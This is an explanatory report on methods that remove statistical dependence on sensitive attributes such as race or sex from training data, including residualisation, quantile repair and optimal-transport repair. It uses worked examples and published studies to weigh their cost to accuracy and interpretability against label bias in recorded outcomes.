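# Removing statistical dependence on sensitive attributes from data: the cost to accuracy and interpretability

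## Proxies, statistical dependence and the methods that remove it

Organisations use statistical models to help decide who receives a loan, a job interview or release before trial. The models learn from records of past cases, which usually differ between men and women, between racial groups and between age groups. Algorithmic fairness, the field that studies the resulting disparities, has produced remedies that change the data before training, the training procedure, or the finished model's predictions. Methods that change the data are called pre-processing. Many of them alter features such as income, test score or number of prior arrests so that these no longer carry information about a sensitive attribute, which is a characteristic such as race, sex or age on which decisions should not improperly depend.

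Much of this work grew out of American discrimination law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court made an employer stop screening applicants by intelligence tests and high-school diplomas, both of which correlated with race. The ruling founded the doctrine of disparate impact, under which an apparently neutral procedure can be unlawful because of its unequal results. Disparate treatment, by contrast, means basing a decision on the sensitive attribute itself. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) applied the doctrine of disparate impact to data in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*. They adopted the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's rule of thumb that one group's rate of success should be at least 80 per cent of another's, and proposed to "repair" a dataset so that no model trained on it could break that rule.

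Altering the data is attractive because one change covers every model later trained on it. A bank or a court can keep using whatever software it likes, including software whose workings it cannot inspect.

### Why deleting the sensitive column is not enough

The simplest precaution, known as fairness through unawareness, is to delete the column that records a sensitive attribute such as race or sex. It fails because other features, called proxies, still carry information about that attribute. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of the name on a résumé, which can reveal gender on its own, and a person's browsing history, which can reveal it through many small clues combined. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), which is about lending, adds ZIP codes, surnames and occupations. It distinguishes simple proxies,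 where one feature is linked to the attribute, from complex proxies, where a set of features is linked to it together.

In *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, Johndrow and Lum (2017) examined six features of criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida: sex, age, number of prior adult offences and three counts of juvenile charges. All six depended on race to a degree that chance could not explain. Models they trained without the race column still predicted very different risks of re-arrest for different races.

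A proxy may also carry legitimate signal, meaning information that is relevant to the true outcome and that the decision-maker may properly use, even if groups differ on it. Sharma's example is the length of an applicant's credit history, which helps a lender judge risk but also gives a reasonably good indication of the applicant's age. Because keeping or deleting the feature keeps or deletes both kinds of information, many researchers have looked for a way to rewrite it instead.

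To find proxies, Ceccon and colleagues train a classifier to predict the sensitive attribute from all the remaining features together. They score it by the chance that it ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member, so 0.5 means no proxies and 1 means complete leakage. Lenders more often check each feature's correlation with the attribute. But a correlation averages over everybody, so it can miss a feature that reveals the attribute for only a few people. Suppose a group makes up a tenth of the population, and a yes/no field is "yes" for one in a hundred of its members and for nobody else. The correlation between the field and the group is only about 0.09, yet a "yes" identifies a member with certainty, and a flexible model can exploit it.

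Sharma therefore looks for the value or range of a feature at which the share of group members is highest, and compares that share with a threshold

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ),

where π is the group's share of the population and B is the strength of evidence required, meaning how many times likelier a member is than a non-member to fall in that range. The adjustment for group size matters a good deal. A fixed threshold of 95 per cent would demand B = 19 for a group that forms half the population and about 614 for a group that forms 3 per cent of it, so that hardly any feature would ever count as a proxy for a small minority.

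### Correlation, independence and statistical parity

A feature is independent of the sensitive attribute when its whole distribution is the same in every group, including the average, the spread and the share of very high and very low values. Nobody can then learn anything about a person's group from the feature. Correlation measures only straight-line relations. For an attribute with two values, such as sex in most datasets, the correlation is zero when the two group averages are equal, however much the distributions differ otherwise. Decorrelation, which changes features until their correlation with the attribute is zero, therefore does not guarantee independence.

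Statistical parity is the corresponding condition on a model's output: predictions have the same distribution in every group. For a yes/no decision, *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues, 2018) defines it as an equal probability of a favourable decision in every group. If all the features taken together are independent of the attribute, then so is anything a model computes from them alone, and its predictions satisfy parity. The economists Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025), who study how to assign unemployed people to training programmes, base their procedure on this fact in *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*. Decorrelating the features from the attribute guarantees only that a linear model's predictions will be uncorrelated with the attribute, which is a weaker condition than parity.

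Whether parity is desirable is a separate matter, and much turns on base rates. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome that the model predicts. Ceccon and colleagues report these rates for several datasets on which fairness researchers regularly test their methods:

| Dataset | Outcome | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (US incomes) | Income above $50,000 | Men: 31.3% | Women: 11.4% |
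| COMPAS (defendants) | No reoffence | White: 60.9% | African American: 47.7% |
| German credit | Good credit risk | Over 25: 72.8% | 25 and under: 57.9% |
| Folktables (employment) | Employed | White: 56.9% | Other: 50.5% |
| NIH (chest images) | Pathology present | Men: 41.1% | Women: 39.8% |

A perfect predictor of income on the Adult data would select 31 per cent of the men and 11 per cent of the women. It would fall far short of statistical parity and fail the 80 per cent rule. On the chest images, a perfect predictor would come close to parity without any intervention. Assuming the recorded outcomes are correct, no predictor can achieve both parity and perfect accuracy when base rates differ.

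In *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, a report on a workshop of about fifty specialists, Chouldechova and Roth (2018) note that courts have data on who gets arrested but not on who commits crimes, and that police make more arrests in places they patrol more heavily. They list statistical parity as one of several competing definitions of fairness. Others equalise false positive rates or the share of positive predictions that turn out correct, and no predictor can satisfy all of these definitions at once except in trivial cases. All of them protect only the average member of a group, with no guarantee for any particular person.

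### What rewriting the data can damage

The most obvious harm is lost signal. If groups differ on something that matters to the outcome, a method that erases the difference also erases some of what a downstream model could have learned. A second harm is distortion of the relations among features. Income and debt are related in the original records, as are age and number of prior convictions, and a method that moves each column separately, or moves the groups by different amounts, can produce combinations that seldom or never occur in reality. The third harm is a change of meaning. After rewriting, a column headed "test score" may hold something closer to a rank within the candidate's own group, and a rule such as "admit above 600" no longer refers to any score that a candidate obtained. Bearth and colleagues point out that a decision tree may be simple as a model and still be unintelligible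 because its variables have lost their everyday meaning.

These harms do not always occur. Removing the dependence hardly changes a feature that is only weakly related to the attribute, and it may improve a feature that measures one group wrongly. Chouldechova and Roth describe a majority whose members hire tutors, sit the SAT (an American university entrance test) several times and report only their best result, and a minority whose members do none of this. Part of the gap between the groups' scores then has nothing to do with ability. Feldman and colleagues point out that lower accuracy may even be the right result if the earlier accuracy came from correctly predicting discriminatory decisions. However, as Chouldechova and Roth observe, a loss of measured accuracy is visible at once, whereas judging the gain requires an assumption about what undistorted data would have looked like.

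### Residualisation

The most economical method regresses each feature on the sensitive attribute and keeps the part that the regression leaves unexplained. Fairlearn, an open-source Python library, provides it as a component called CorrelationRemover. Let **S** be the column or columns that hold the sensitive attribute, s̄ their average, and z one of the other features. The program first finds the weights w that minimise the sum of squared errors

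‖ z − (**S** − s̄) w ‖².

This is an ordinary linear regression of the feature on the centred sensitive columns. The program then subtracts what the regression predicts,

z* = z − (**S** − s̄) w,

repeats the operation for every feature, and drops the sensitive columns from the dataset. A user who wants to remove only part of the correlation sets a number α between 0 and 1, and the output becomes

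α × (filtered data) + (1 − α) × (original data).

At α = 1 the correlation is gone, and at α = 0 nothing has changed.

When there is a single sensitive attribute with two values, w equals the difference between the group averages. Feldman and colleagues illustrate their own method with invented test scores that can also illustrate residualisation. Women average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. If the groups are of equal size, residualisation subtracts 75 points from every woman's score and adds 75 points to every man's. Both groups then average 475, and the correlation between score and sex is zero, but the standard deviations are unchanged. About 6.7 per cent of women and 0.13 per cent of men now score above 625, so the odds that an adjusted score in that range belongs to a woman are roughly fifty to one.

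The gap between decorrelation and independence is even clearer in yes/no fields. Suppose that 40 per cent of group A and 60 per cent of an equally large group B are on Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, and that the data record this as 1 or 0. This column only weakly indicates a person's group. Residualisation changes group A's entries to 1.1 and 0.1, and group B's to 0.9 and −0.1. Both groups now average 0.5, but each of the four values occurs in only one group, so a decision tree, which splits data at cut-off points, could recover everyone's group from this column alone.

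Fairlearn's *Preprocessing* guide notes that zero correlation does not imply statistical independence. Non-linear relations may survive, so CorrelationRemover is best suited to linear and generalised linear models. The guide demonstrates the tool on hospital records in which race correlated only weakly with length of stay, earlier inpatient days and Medicare coverage. The change to the data was mild, as CorrelationRemover brought these correlations to zero and left those among the other columns in place.

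The method suits linear models. *Learning Fair and Interpretable Representations via Linear Orthogonalization* (He, Burghardt and Lerman, 2019) treats each column of the dataset as an arrow in a space with one dimension per record. Columns uncorrelated with the sensitive attribute are at right angles to it, and residualisation projects a feature onto the nearest such column. Of all the columns uncorrelated with the attribute, this projection correlates most highly with the original feature. He and colleagues also show that a linear regression on the projected features has the same coefficients as a regression on the original features that includes the sensitive attribute as a control, but its predictions omit the attribute's own contribution. In the three datasets they studied, the altered features correlated with the originals at 0.993 to 0.994 on average, from which they conclude that the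 features remain as interpretable as before. That is surely right for most columns. But an average over a hundred columns can stay high even when the two or three that matter change a lot, and a high correlation does not help with a column like the one for Medicare.

### Quantile repair

Feldman and colleagues equalise whole distributions across groups, one feature at a time. Their algorithm finds each value's rank within its group and replaces the value with the one at that rank in a distribution common to all groups.

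1. Within each group x, find the rank of every value y, that is, the share of the group at or below it. Call this F_x(y).
2. For every rank u, read off the value that stands at that rank in each group, F_x⁻¹(u), and take the median of these values. The medians together define a common distribution A.
3. Replace each value y by the value that has the same rank in the common distribution: ȳ = F_A⁻¹(F_x(y)).

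The median is used because it defines the common distribution that all the groups can reach with the least total effort. If each distribution is pictured as a heap of sand, the effort of reshaping one heap into another is the amount of sand moved times the distance it is carried. The order of people within each group stays the same. Only the features change, so a downstream model can still learn from the recorded outcomes.

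In the test-score example there are two groups, and the median of two numbers is their midpoint. A woman who stands k standard deviations above her group's average has a score of 550 + 100k, a man in the same position has 400 + 50k, and the midpoint is 475 + 75k. The common distribution therefore has an average of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 both receive 625. Feldman and colleagues place these two people at the 95th percentile. Two standard deviations above the average is in fact about the 98th; at the 95th the scores would be roughly 714 and 482, and both would become 598. The slip does not affect the method. Side by side, residualisation and quantile repair treat the same people as follows:

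| Position in own group | Original: woman / man | Residualised: woman / man | Quantile repair: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16th percentile | 450 / 350 | 375 / 425 | 400 |
| 50th percentile | 550 / 400 | 475 / 475 | 475 |
| 84th percentile | 650 / 450 | 575 / 525 | 550 |
| 98th percentile | 750 / 500 | 675 / 575 | 625 |

Residualisation leaves high-scoring women ahead of equally ranked men and puts low-scoring women behind them. Quantile repair removes the difference at every rank, but it separates people who had equal scores. A woman who scored 500 drops to about 438, while a man who scored 500 rises to 625. If the test measures the same ability in both groups, the repair has given different scores to two people of equal ability. If something unrelated to ability both lowered and compressed the men's scores, the repair may have corrected the distortion. Deciding between these explanations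 requires information beyond the scores.

The procedure needs values that can be ordered, so Feldman and colleagues discarded unordered categories such as occupation before applying it. It also needs enough people in every group to estimate ranks, and in their implementation the smallest group determines how finely the ranks divide. Protecting several attributes at once means treating each combination (white women, non-white women and so on) as a separate group, but He and colleagues object that the number of combinations doubles with every additional yes/no attribute, and the amount of data needed grows accordingly. Software libraries distribute the method under the name Disparate Impact Remover. The Alan Turing Institute cautions on its *Disparate Impact Remover* page that the method may discard predictive information and may create distributions that match nothing in the real world.

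Johndrow and Lum explain that the plain version of the algorithm fails on yes/no fields because it moves every "yes" to one common value and every "no" to another, so the groups differ exactly as much as before. They solve this by breaking ties at random. With the Medicare figures above, those in group A who are not on Medicare occupy the lowest 60 per cent of ranks in their group, and each of them draws a rank at random from that range. In group B, those on Medicare draw from the highest 60 per cent. If the common distribution has half the people on Medicare, everyone with a rank above 0.5 becomes a "yes". One in six of the group A members who are not on Medicare is then recorded as being on it, and one in six of the group B members who are on Medicare is recorded as not being on it. The column is now independent of the group, but a random subset of its entries is false.

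### Why repairing each feature separately can fail

Feldman and colleagues repair each feature separately, so each repaired column is independent of the sensitive attribute, but the columns together may not be. For example, high earners might have large debts in one group and small debts in the other. Quantile repair gives both groups the same distribution of income and the same distribution of debt, but it preserves everyone's rank within their group, and therefore how income and debt are related in each group. A person with a high income and a large debt still probably belongs to the first group, so any model that uses both columns can predict group membership.

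Johndrow and Lum tested this in a simulation with 10,000 records. They drew one feature from a bell curve with a slightly different centre for each of two groups, and made a second feature depend on the first far more strongly in one group than in the other. A regression on the original features gave the groups clearly different predictions. Repairing each feature separately narrowed the difference, but one group still had a much longer tail of high predictions. The tail disappeared only when they adjusted the second feature to account for the first. They then applied this sequential procedure to the Florida records.

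Adjusting features jointly requires estimating the distribution of each one given the sensitive attribute and all the features already adjusted. Bearth and colleagues consider these distributions very hard to estimate without strong assumptions, especially when the features are continuous. In their study of Swiss unemployment programmes, they adjusted each feature separately and accepted that this does not guarantee joint independence. Johndrow and Lum themselves see some merit in adjusting features separately, because each column stays fairly easy to interpret. For example, a count of prior arrests becomes a race-adjusted count of prior arrests.

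### Joint repair by optimal transport

Joint repair moves all the features together, so that their joint distribution becomes the same in every group. Del Barrio, Gamboa, Gordaliza and Loubes worked out a way to do this with optimal transport. Their method treats each record as a point in a space with one dimension per feature. Optimal transport finds the way of turning one distribution of points into another that minimises the average squared distance the points move, and the square root of that minimum is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. The method moves both groups to their Wasserstein barycentre, the distribution that minimises the sum of the squared Wasserstein distances to the two originals, with each term weighted by the size of its group.

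For two groups, the program first calculates the squared distance between every record in one group and every record in the other. It then solves a linear optimisation problem to find the matching with the smallest average squared distance. Because the groups are seldom the same size, a record may have several partners, each with a certain weight. For each matched pair x₀ and x₁, the program computes the weighted average π₀x₀ + π₁x₁ as the new point, where π₀ and π₁ are the groups' shares of the population.

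When a record has several partners, there are two ways to repair it. The first gives the record a single new position, the average over all its partners. This keeps the dataset the same size, but del Barrio and colleagues point out that the two groups' new positions do not coincide exactly, so some dependence remains. The second, which they prefer, splits the record into weighted copies, one for each partner. Both groups then consist of the same points with the same weights, so no classifier can distinguish them. However, the dataset grows, and one person may appear in it several times with different values.

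For a single feature, joint repair is the same as quantile repair, except that the common distribution is an average weighted by group size, whereas Feldman and colleagues use the midpoint. If four-fifths of the test-takers in the earlier example were women, the common average would be 520 instead of 475, and the men's scores would have to move much further than the women's. With several features, distances depend on the units of measurement, so someone has to decide how many test points count as much as a year of age.

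The methods described so far differ in how much dependence they remove, but none of them makes an exception for dependence that arises through features a decision-maker may properly use. Conditional repair is a narrower alternative that removes dependence only among people who are alike on those features.

### Partial repair

Full removal may reduce accuracy or interpretability more than the user will accept, so most methods have an adjustable strength. Feldman and colleagues describe two forms of partial repair. Their geometric repair moves every value a fraction λ of the way towards its fully repaired value. At λ = 0.5, the woman with 750 goes to 687.5 and the man with 500 to 562.5. Their combinatorial repair moves a value part of the way by rank, choosing only among values that already occur at the same rank in one of the groups. However, it can reverse the order of two people in the same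 group.

The scale does not run in the same direction in every paper. For Feldman and colleagues and for del Barrio and colleagues, λ = 0 is the original data and λ = 1 is full repair, and Fairlearn's α runs the same way. The paper by He and colleagues reverses the scale, so λ = 0 is full removal and λ = 1 leaves the data unchanged. A setting of 0.2 copied from one paper to another may therefore produce nearly complete removal or hardly any.

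Repairing the data halfway does not necessarily remove half the dependence. Del Barrio and colleagues give a counterexample in which one group's values are spread evenly between K and K + 1, and the other's between −K − 1 and −K. Geometric repair moves both groups towards the middle, but a value still reveals its group until the two ranges overlap, which happens only when λ exceeds 2K/(2K + 1). With K = 10 that threshold is just over 0.95, so a dataset that is 95 per cent repaired may still reveal the attribute perfectly. The example is extreme, since real groups overlap far more, but it shows that λ measures how far the data have moved, not how much a model can still learn about the attribute.

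del Barrio and colleagues propose random repair instead. For each record, the program uses the fully repaired version with probability λ and the original otherwise. The probability of any event, such as a score above 600, can then differ between the groups by at most 1 − λ. The drawback is that two applicants with identical records may end up with different ones, because the program repaired one and not the other.

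### New records and the attribute at prediction time

If a downstream model is trained on altered data, every new applicant's record must go through the same transformation. In all of the methods above, that transformation depends on the applicant's group. CorrelationRemover applies the regression weights from the original dataset to new records, which must contain the sensitive columns, and then drops those columns. Quantile repair uses the applicant's rank within a group, so it also requires the applicant's group as an input.

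Joint repair matches only the records it was computed on, so a new record has no match. In *A Proposal of Smooth Interpolation to Optimal Transport for Restoring Biased Data*, De-Diego, Gordaliza and López-Fidalgo (2025) note that solving the whole problem again with the new records included would take considerable computation. They propose instead to extend the existing matching to a continuous map for each group. A first version of the map sends any new point to the repaired position of an existing record, and a smoothing step then removes the jumps. Each new record is repaired with the map for its group. This approach assumes that new applicants resemble the old ones, as do methods that reuse stored regression weights or stored ranks.

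This dependence on the attribute is legally awkward because a method meant to prevent disparate impact may itself look like disparate treatment if its decisions take a person's race or sex into account. Bearth and colleagues make the dependence explicit, although their purpose is to make decisions easier to understand. Their procedure learns a decision tree from repaired features and then translates each cut-off back to the original scale, separately for every group. In the test-score example, a single cut-off of 625 on the repaired scores is equivalent to cut-offs of 750 for women and 500 for men on the original scores.

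Sharma's method does not require new applicants to state their group. A program learns a correction from records in which the attribute is known or estimated, then adds it to the proxy feature. The correction depends only on an applicant's other, non-proxy features. During training, the program tries to lower the highest concentration of group members at any value of the adjusted feature while keeping the correction small. The method limits only what a single feature reveals about the attribute and does not make the features jointly independent of it.

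Many lenders do not know their applicants' race and estimate it from surname and address. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that repairs based on such estimates can fail, because predictions that are independent of the most probable group need not be independent of the true one. For example, suppose that in four neighbourhoods of equal size, 90, 60, 40 and 10 per cent of the residents belong to a certain group. The estimate assigns everyone in the first two neighbourhoods to the group and everyone in the other two to the rest of the population. A lender that approves all applicants from the first and third neighbourhoods, and no others, approves half of each estimated group, but it approves 65 per cent of the people who really belong to the group and 35 per cent of everyone else.

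## A worked example: when removal loses signal and when it restores it

An invented example shows how the same adjustment can damage a dataset or repair it. An employer wants to predict how much each applicant will produce, using the only feature it has, years of experience. The applicants belong to two groups of equal size. According to the employer's records, the first group averages 10 years of experience and the second averages 6, with a standard deviation of 3 years in each. Experience is therefore a proxy for group membership, and the employer decides to residualise it.

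The overall average is 8 years, so residualisation subtracts 2 years from everyone in the first group and adds 2 years to everyone in the second, bringing both group averages to 8. If both distributions have the same bell shape, they are now identical, and adjusted experience is independent of the group. Quantile repair and joint repair would make the same change here, so the results below do not depend on which of the three methods is used.

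Accuracy can be measured by explained variance, which is the share of the variation in output that the predictions account for, and by root mean square error (RMSE), which is the typical size of an error in units of output. Both calculations start from the variance of recorded experience, which is 13 before the adjustment. Of this, 3² = 9 is variance within the groups and 2² = 4 is variance between them, because each group's average lies 2 years from the overall average. The adjustment removes the variance between groups, leaving 9.

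### Case A: the gap in experience is real

Suppose first that the records are correct and that a year of experience is worth two units of output in either group:

output = 2 × experience + noise,

where the noise averages zero and has a standard deviation of 4. Experience contributes 2² × 13 = 52 to the variance of output and noise contributes 4² = 16, which makes 68. A model trained on the original records learns the correct formula. It explains 52/68 = 76 per cent of the variance, and its RMSE is 4, the noise alone.

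A model trained on adjusted experience also learns that a year is worth two units, since that is true within each group. But adjusted experience explains only 2² × 9 = 36 of the total variance of 68, or 53 per cent. Predictions are now 4 units too low on average for the first group (2 missing years at 2 units each) and 4 units too high for the second. Together with the noise, this gives an RMSE of √(4² + 4²) = 5.7.

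Two applicants with 8 years of experience, one from each group, can both be expected to produce 16 units. After the adjustment they have 6 and 10 years, and the model predicts 12 and 20 units. An applicant from the first group with 9 years ranks behind one from the second group with 6. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, describe this outcome as discrimination against the group that performs better. The adjustment removed only legitimate signal, and no downstream model can recover it from the adjusted column. Theorems extend this limit to much more general settings.

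### Case B: the records of experience are wrong

Suppose instead that both groups really average 8 years, with the same standard deviation of 3. Applicants in the first group overstate their experience by 2 years, and the application form leaves out 2 years of informal work that applicants in the second group have done. Output follows true experience:

output = 2 × true experience + noise.

The variance of output is now 2² × 9 + 16 = 52. Recorded experience varies together with output only through its true part, so their covariance is 2 × 9 = 18. The best straight-line prediction from the original records gives each recorded year a weight of 18/13, or about 1.4 units instead of 2, and accounts for 18²/13 = 24.9 of the variance. That is 24.9/52 = 48 per cent. The RMSE is √(52 − 24.9) = 5.2. (With bell-shaped distributions, a model that can fit curves would reduce this only in the second decimal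 place.)

As before, residualisation subtracts 2 years from the first group and adds 2 to the second, but this time it happens to reverse the recording error, so adjusted experience equals true experience. It explains 36/52 = 69 per cent of the variance, and the RMSE falls to 4. The two applicants with 8 recorded years have 6 and 10 true years. The original model would have predicted 16 for both. The model using adjusted experience predicts 12 and 20, which were wrong in case A but are right here.

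Group-specific errors of this kind do occur. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) cites research on dating websites which found that both men and women overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. An analyst who treated the errors as random would overestimate the difference in height between men and women.

### Case C: the records of output are wrong as well

The third case keeps the errors in experience from case B and adds errors in output. Supervisors, say, credit members of the first group with 4 units more than they produce and members of the second with 4 units less. For the first group, then,

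recorded output = 2 × true experience + noise + 4
= 2 × (true experience + 2) + noise
= 2 × recorded experience + noise.

The same steps with minus signs give the same last line for the second group, and that line is the formula from case A. The employer's data on group, experience and output have the same joint distribution as in case A.

Measured accuracy therefore changes as it did in the earlier case. The adjustment lowers explained variance from 76 to 53 per cent and raises the RMSE from 4 to 5.7 when predictions are compared with recorded output, but it improves accuracy when they are compared with true output. The model trained on the original records overestimates the first group by 4 units and underestimates the second by 4, so its true RMSE is √(4² + 4²) = 5.7. The model trained on adjusted experience makes neither error, and its true RMSE is 4.

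| | Explained variance, before → after | RMSE, before → after | Average output of the two applicants with 8 recorded years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 76% → 53% | 4.0 → 5.7 | 16 and 16 |
| Case B | 48% → 69% | 5.2 → 4.0 | 12 and 20 |
| Case C, against recorded output | 76% → 53% | 4.0 → 5.7 | 16 and 16 |
| Case C, against true output | 38% → 69% | 5.7 → 4.0 | 12 and 20 |

### Telling the cases apart

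Residualisation makes the same change in all three cases because its formula uses only the feature and the sensitive attribute. Fairlearn's demonstration on hospital records displays the outcome, readmission within 30 days, only for completeness. The quantile repair of Feldman and colleagues does not use the outcome either, so neither method can distinguish a real difference between groups from a recording error.

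Where recorded output is correct, as in cases A and B, an employer can settle the question by testing both models on held-out data, meaning records kept aside during training. The test would show a loss from removal in case A and a gain in case B. The employer could also compare people from different groups who have the same recorded experience. They produce equally in case A, while the second group produces 8 units more in case B. But no test on the employer's records can separate case A from case C, even with a larger dataset, because the records are the same in both cases.

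Statisticians call the problem in case C label bias. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, define it as measurement error in the outcome of interest. Using arrest records to measure crime is an example. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) points out that the true outcome usually cannot be measured, so anyone who judges a model by it has to assume something about it.

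Friedler and colleagues name two such assumptions. Under "what you see is what you get", the recorded features accurately reflect the qualities that matter, as in case A. Under "we're all equal", the groups do not differ in those qualities, so any recorded gap is an error, as in cases B and C. One of their examples of a recorded feature is years of experience, which stands in for knowledge of a job. They add that someone may adopt the second assumption without believing it, because they think the groups differ for reasons outside their members' control, such as the quality of local schools, and that a decision-maker should disregard such differences. An employer who takes that view may want the adjustment even in case A and accept that it would reduce accuracy.

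The four-year gap may be only partly real. Suppose the data look as they do in cases A and C, and a share r of the gap is real. The model fitted to the original records then mispredicts each group's true output by 4 × (1 − r) units on average, and the model fitted to the adjusted records mispredicts it by 4 × r. Removal improves true accuracy if less than half of the gap is real and reduces it if more than half is. At exactly half, both models have an RMSE of 4.5.

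### Experiments with two sets of outcomes

Researchers can test this reasoning where they have both a biased and a more accurate version of the outcome. *Unlocking Fairness* (Wick, Panda and Tristan, 2019) created such data by simulation. One experiment treated the reoffences recorded in the COMPAS data on Florida defendants as the truth, and generated biased labels from them by a random process whose strength could be varied. The researchers then trained several models on the biased labels, some with methods that push selection rates towards statistical parity. These fairer models were sometimes less accurate than the ordinary model when tested against the biased labels, but they were more accurate when tested against the original labels, on test data in which the groups had equal base rates. This advantage grew with the amount of label bias.

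Wick and colleagues also ran the test without equalising the base rates. Fairness then reduced accuracy when label bias was slight and improved it when label bias was strong enough. The experience example has a similar turning point. The simulation shows that both patterns can arise on realistic data, but it cannot show how much label bias real records contain, because the experimenters added the bias themselves. Their methods changed the training objective or the weights of the training examples, not the features.

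In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) studied real rather than simulated bias. They used a dataset of 856 pupils that records both how people guessed each pupil would do at school and how the pupil actually did. They trained models on the guesses. When they scored the models against further guesses, increasing fairness reduced accuracy. When they scored the same models against actual results, fairness and accuracy rose together, and the methods with the best trade-off on the guesses did worse. One of the methods in their benchmark repairs features, but they report the pattern for fairness methods generally. This is the closest real counterpart to case C, although the dataset is small and Defrance and colleagues expect that some bias remains even in the actual results.

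Biased labels can also distort measurements of fairness. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) examines models that outline objects in images, and scores them by how much their outlines overlap with the labelled ones. On photographs of celebrities, when label corruption rose from 50 to 75 per cent, the gap in scores between groups shrank from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points measured against the corrupted labels, but grew from 5.5 to 17.0 points measured against clean ones. A developer who adjusted the model to close the gap measured with corrupted labels could have widened the true gap.

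Removing dependence does not correct label bias in general. It worked in case C because the groups were truly equal and the errors were constant shifts. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) analyses a different model of biased labelling, in which requiring equal approval rates among those recorded as qualified recovers the most accurate classifier, but requiring statistical parity does not. When Wick and colleagues biased the training sample by under-representing successful members of the protected group, two of their three fair methods overcorrected and became unfair to the other group. Residualisation could do the same, because it estimates the gap from whatever sample it receives.

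### When less information gives better predictions

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a condition under which leaving out information improves predictions of the true outcome. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the recorded outcome, Z the information that may be left out and X everything else in the model. One model predicts Y′ from X and Z, the other from X alone. If the fuller model's predictions have zero or negative covariance with Y among people with the same X, then the smaller model predicts Y at least as well, and strictly better if Z affects the fuller model's predictions at all.

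The theorem applies to the experience example. A prediction from original experience equals a prediction from adjusted experience plus 4 units for the first group or minus 4 for the second, so residualising is equivalent to dropping the group (Z) from a model that also contains adjusted experience (X). In case C, true output does not depend on the group once adjusted experience is known, so the covariance is zero and removal must help. In case A, the covariance is positive, so the theorem does not guarantee that removal helps.

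Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also show that if the recorded outcome differs from the true one only by random noise, unrelated to any of the features, then more information never hurts. An employer can therefore justify removal by pointing to errors in measuring output only if those errors are related to the group or to something connected with it.

Their main example is policing. If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one from a heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences, because police there detect more of them. But that person is more likely to be arrested again. If neighbourhood itself has little influence on crime, a model that includes it will predict arrests better but crime worse.

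### Checking the measurements

The most direct way to tell the cases apart is to measure the true outcome, and a small sample may be enough. Suppose the employer carefully measures the output of 25 people from each group, all with the same recorded experience. In case A the two averages should be equal. In case C the second group's average should be 8 units higher, and the standard error of the difference is only 4 × √(2/25) = 1.1. Real biases are seldom this large or regular, but Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also recommend collecting true outcomes for a subset of people, even one too small to train a model on, and using them to decide which features to include.

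Correcting the outcome labels in training data can also improve a model. In an experiment on photographs of faces, *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) reports that F1 (a score that balances missed cases against false alarms) improved by about 10 per cent when the model was trained on corrected labels for whether a person's mouth was slightly open, instead of the original, inconsistent ones.

American hospitals use risk scores to choose patients for extra-care programmes, and many of the scores predict a patient's future costs instead of future illness. White patients tend to have better access to care and so incur higher costs than equally sick Black patients. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a synthetic version of real patient data to train two models to predict costs. One used 150 predictors, and the other used 128, leaving out demographic details and past costs. They checked which patients had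 at least three chronic diseases the following year. However many places the programme had, the smaller model identified more of these patients, and it also selected more Black patients. The larger model would have looked better if the researchers had only had data on costs.

When nobody can observe the true outcome, an analyst can still test how much the results depend on assumptions about it. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues did this with 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county, simulating true reoffending under many assumptions about the effect of neighbourhood. Leaving out neighbourhood improved the predictions when people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record. It worsened the predictions when those people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend.

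Auditing the features is a separate task, for which Jacobs and Wallach recommend borrowing the social sciences' tests of measurement. An employer could ask applicants for their work history twice and see whether the answers agree, or compare the answers with pension records. Agreement is reassuring only if the second source does not share the faults of the first. Jacobs and Wallach warn that two risk scores based on arrests will probably agree, and that their agreement is little evidence that either measures crime. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) proposes a statistical test of whether an algorithm predicts what it is meant to predict, and notes that an algorithm can satisfy fairness criteria while predicting the wrong thing.

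An audit may also reveal an error that no shift can correct. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied 77,836 American adults. A family history of colorectal cancer was reported by 5.9 per cent of Black participants and 8.4 per cent of white participants, although Black participants had a higher rate of the cancer. Black participants were also more often unsure of their family history. White participants who reported a family history had 80 per cent higher odds of cancer than those who did not, compared with only 2 per cent higher odds among Black participants, which suggests that the records for Black participants were less reliable. Residualisation would give both groups the same average for family history, but a linear model would still apply a single weight to both. Randomised quantile repair would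 change some answers from "no" to "yes" without identifying which ones were wrong.

Zink and colleagues instead gave the model each participant's race and let the weight of family history differ by race. The probability that the model ranked a person who developed cancer above one who didn't increased only slightly, from 0.606 to 0.613. However, the model no longer underestimated Black participants' risk, and their share of the higher-risk half rose from 66 to 74 per cent. Here, using race in the prediction corrected for a measurement error that differed by race.

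## What theorems say about the cost in accuracy

In case A of the worked example, residualisation raised the typical error from 4 to 5.7 units. Such a loss of accuracy can have two sources. First, predictions that satisfy statistical parity may be less accurate whatever method the employer uses to obtain them, including adjusting the predictions of a finished model. Second, altering the data may reduce accuracy further, because the alteration has to prevent disparities in every prediction that anyone could make from the data, including those that don't interest the employer.

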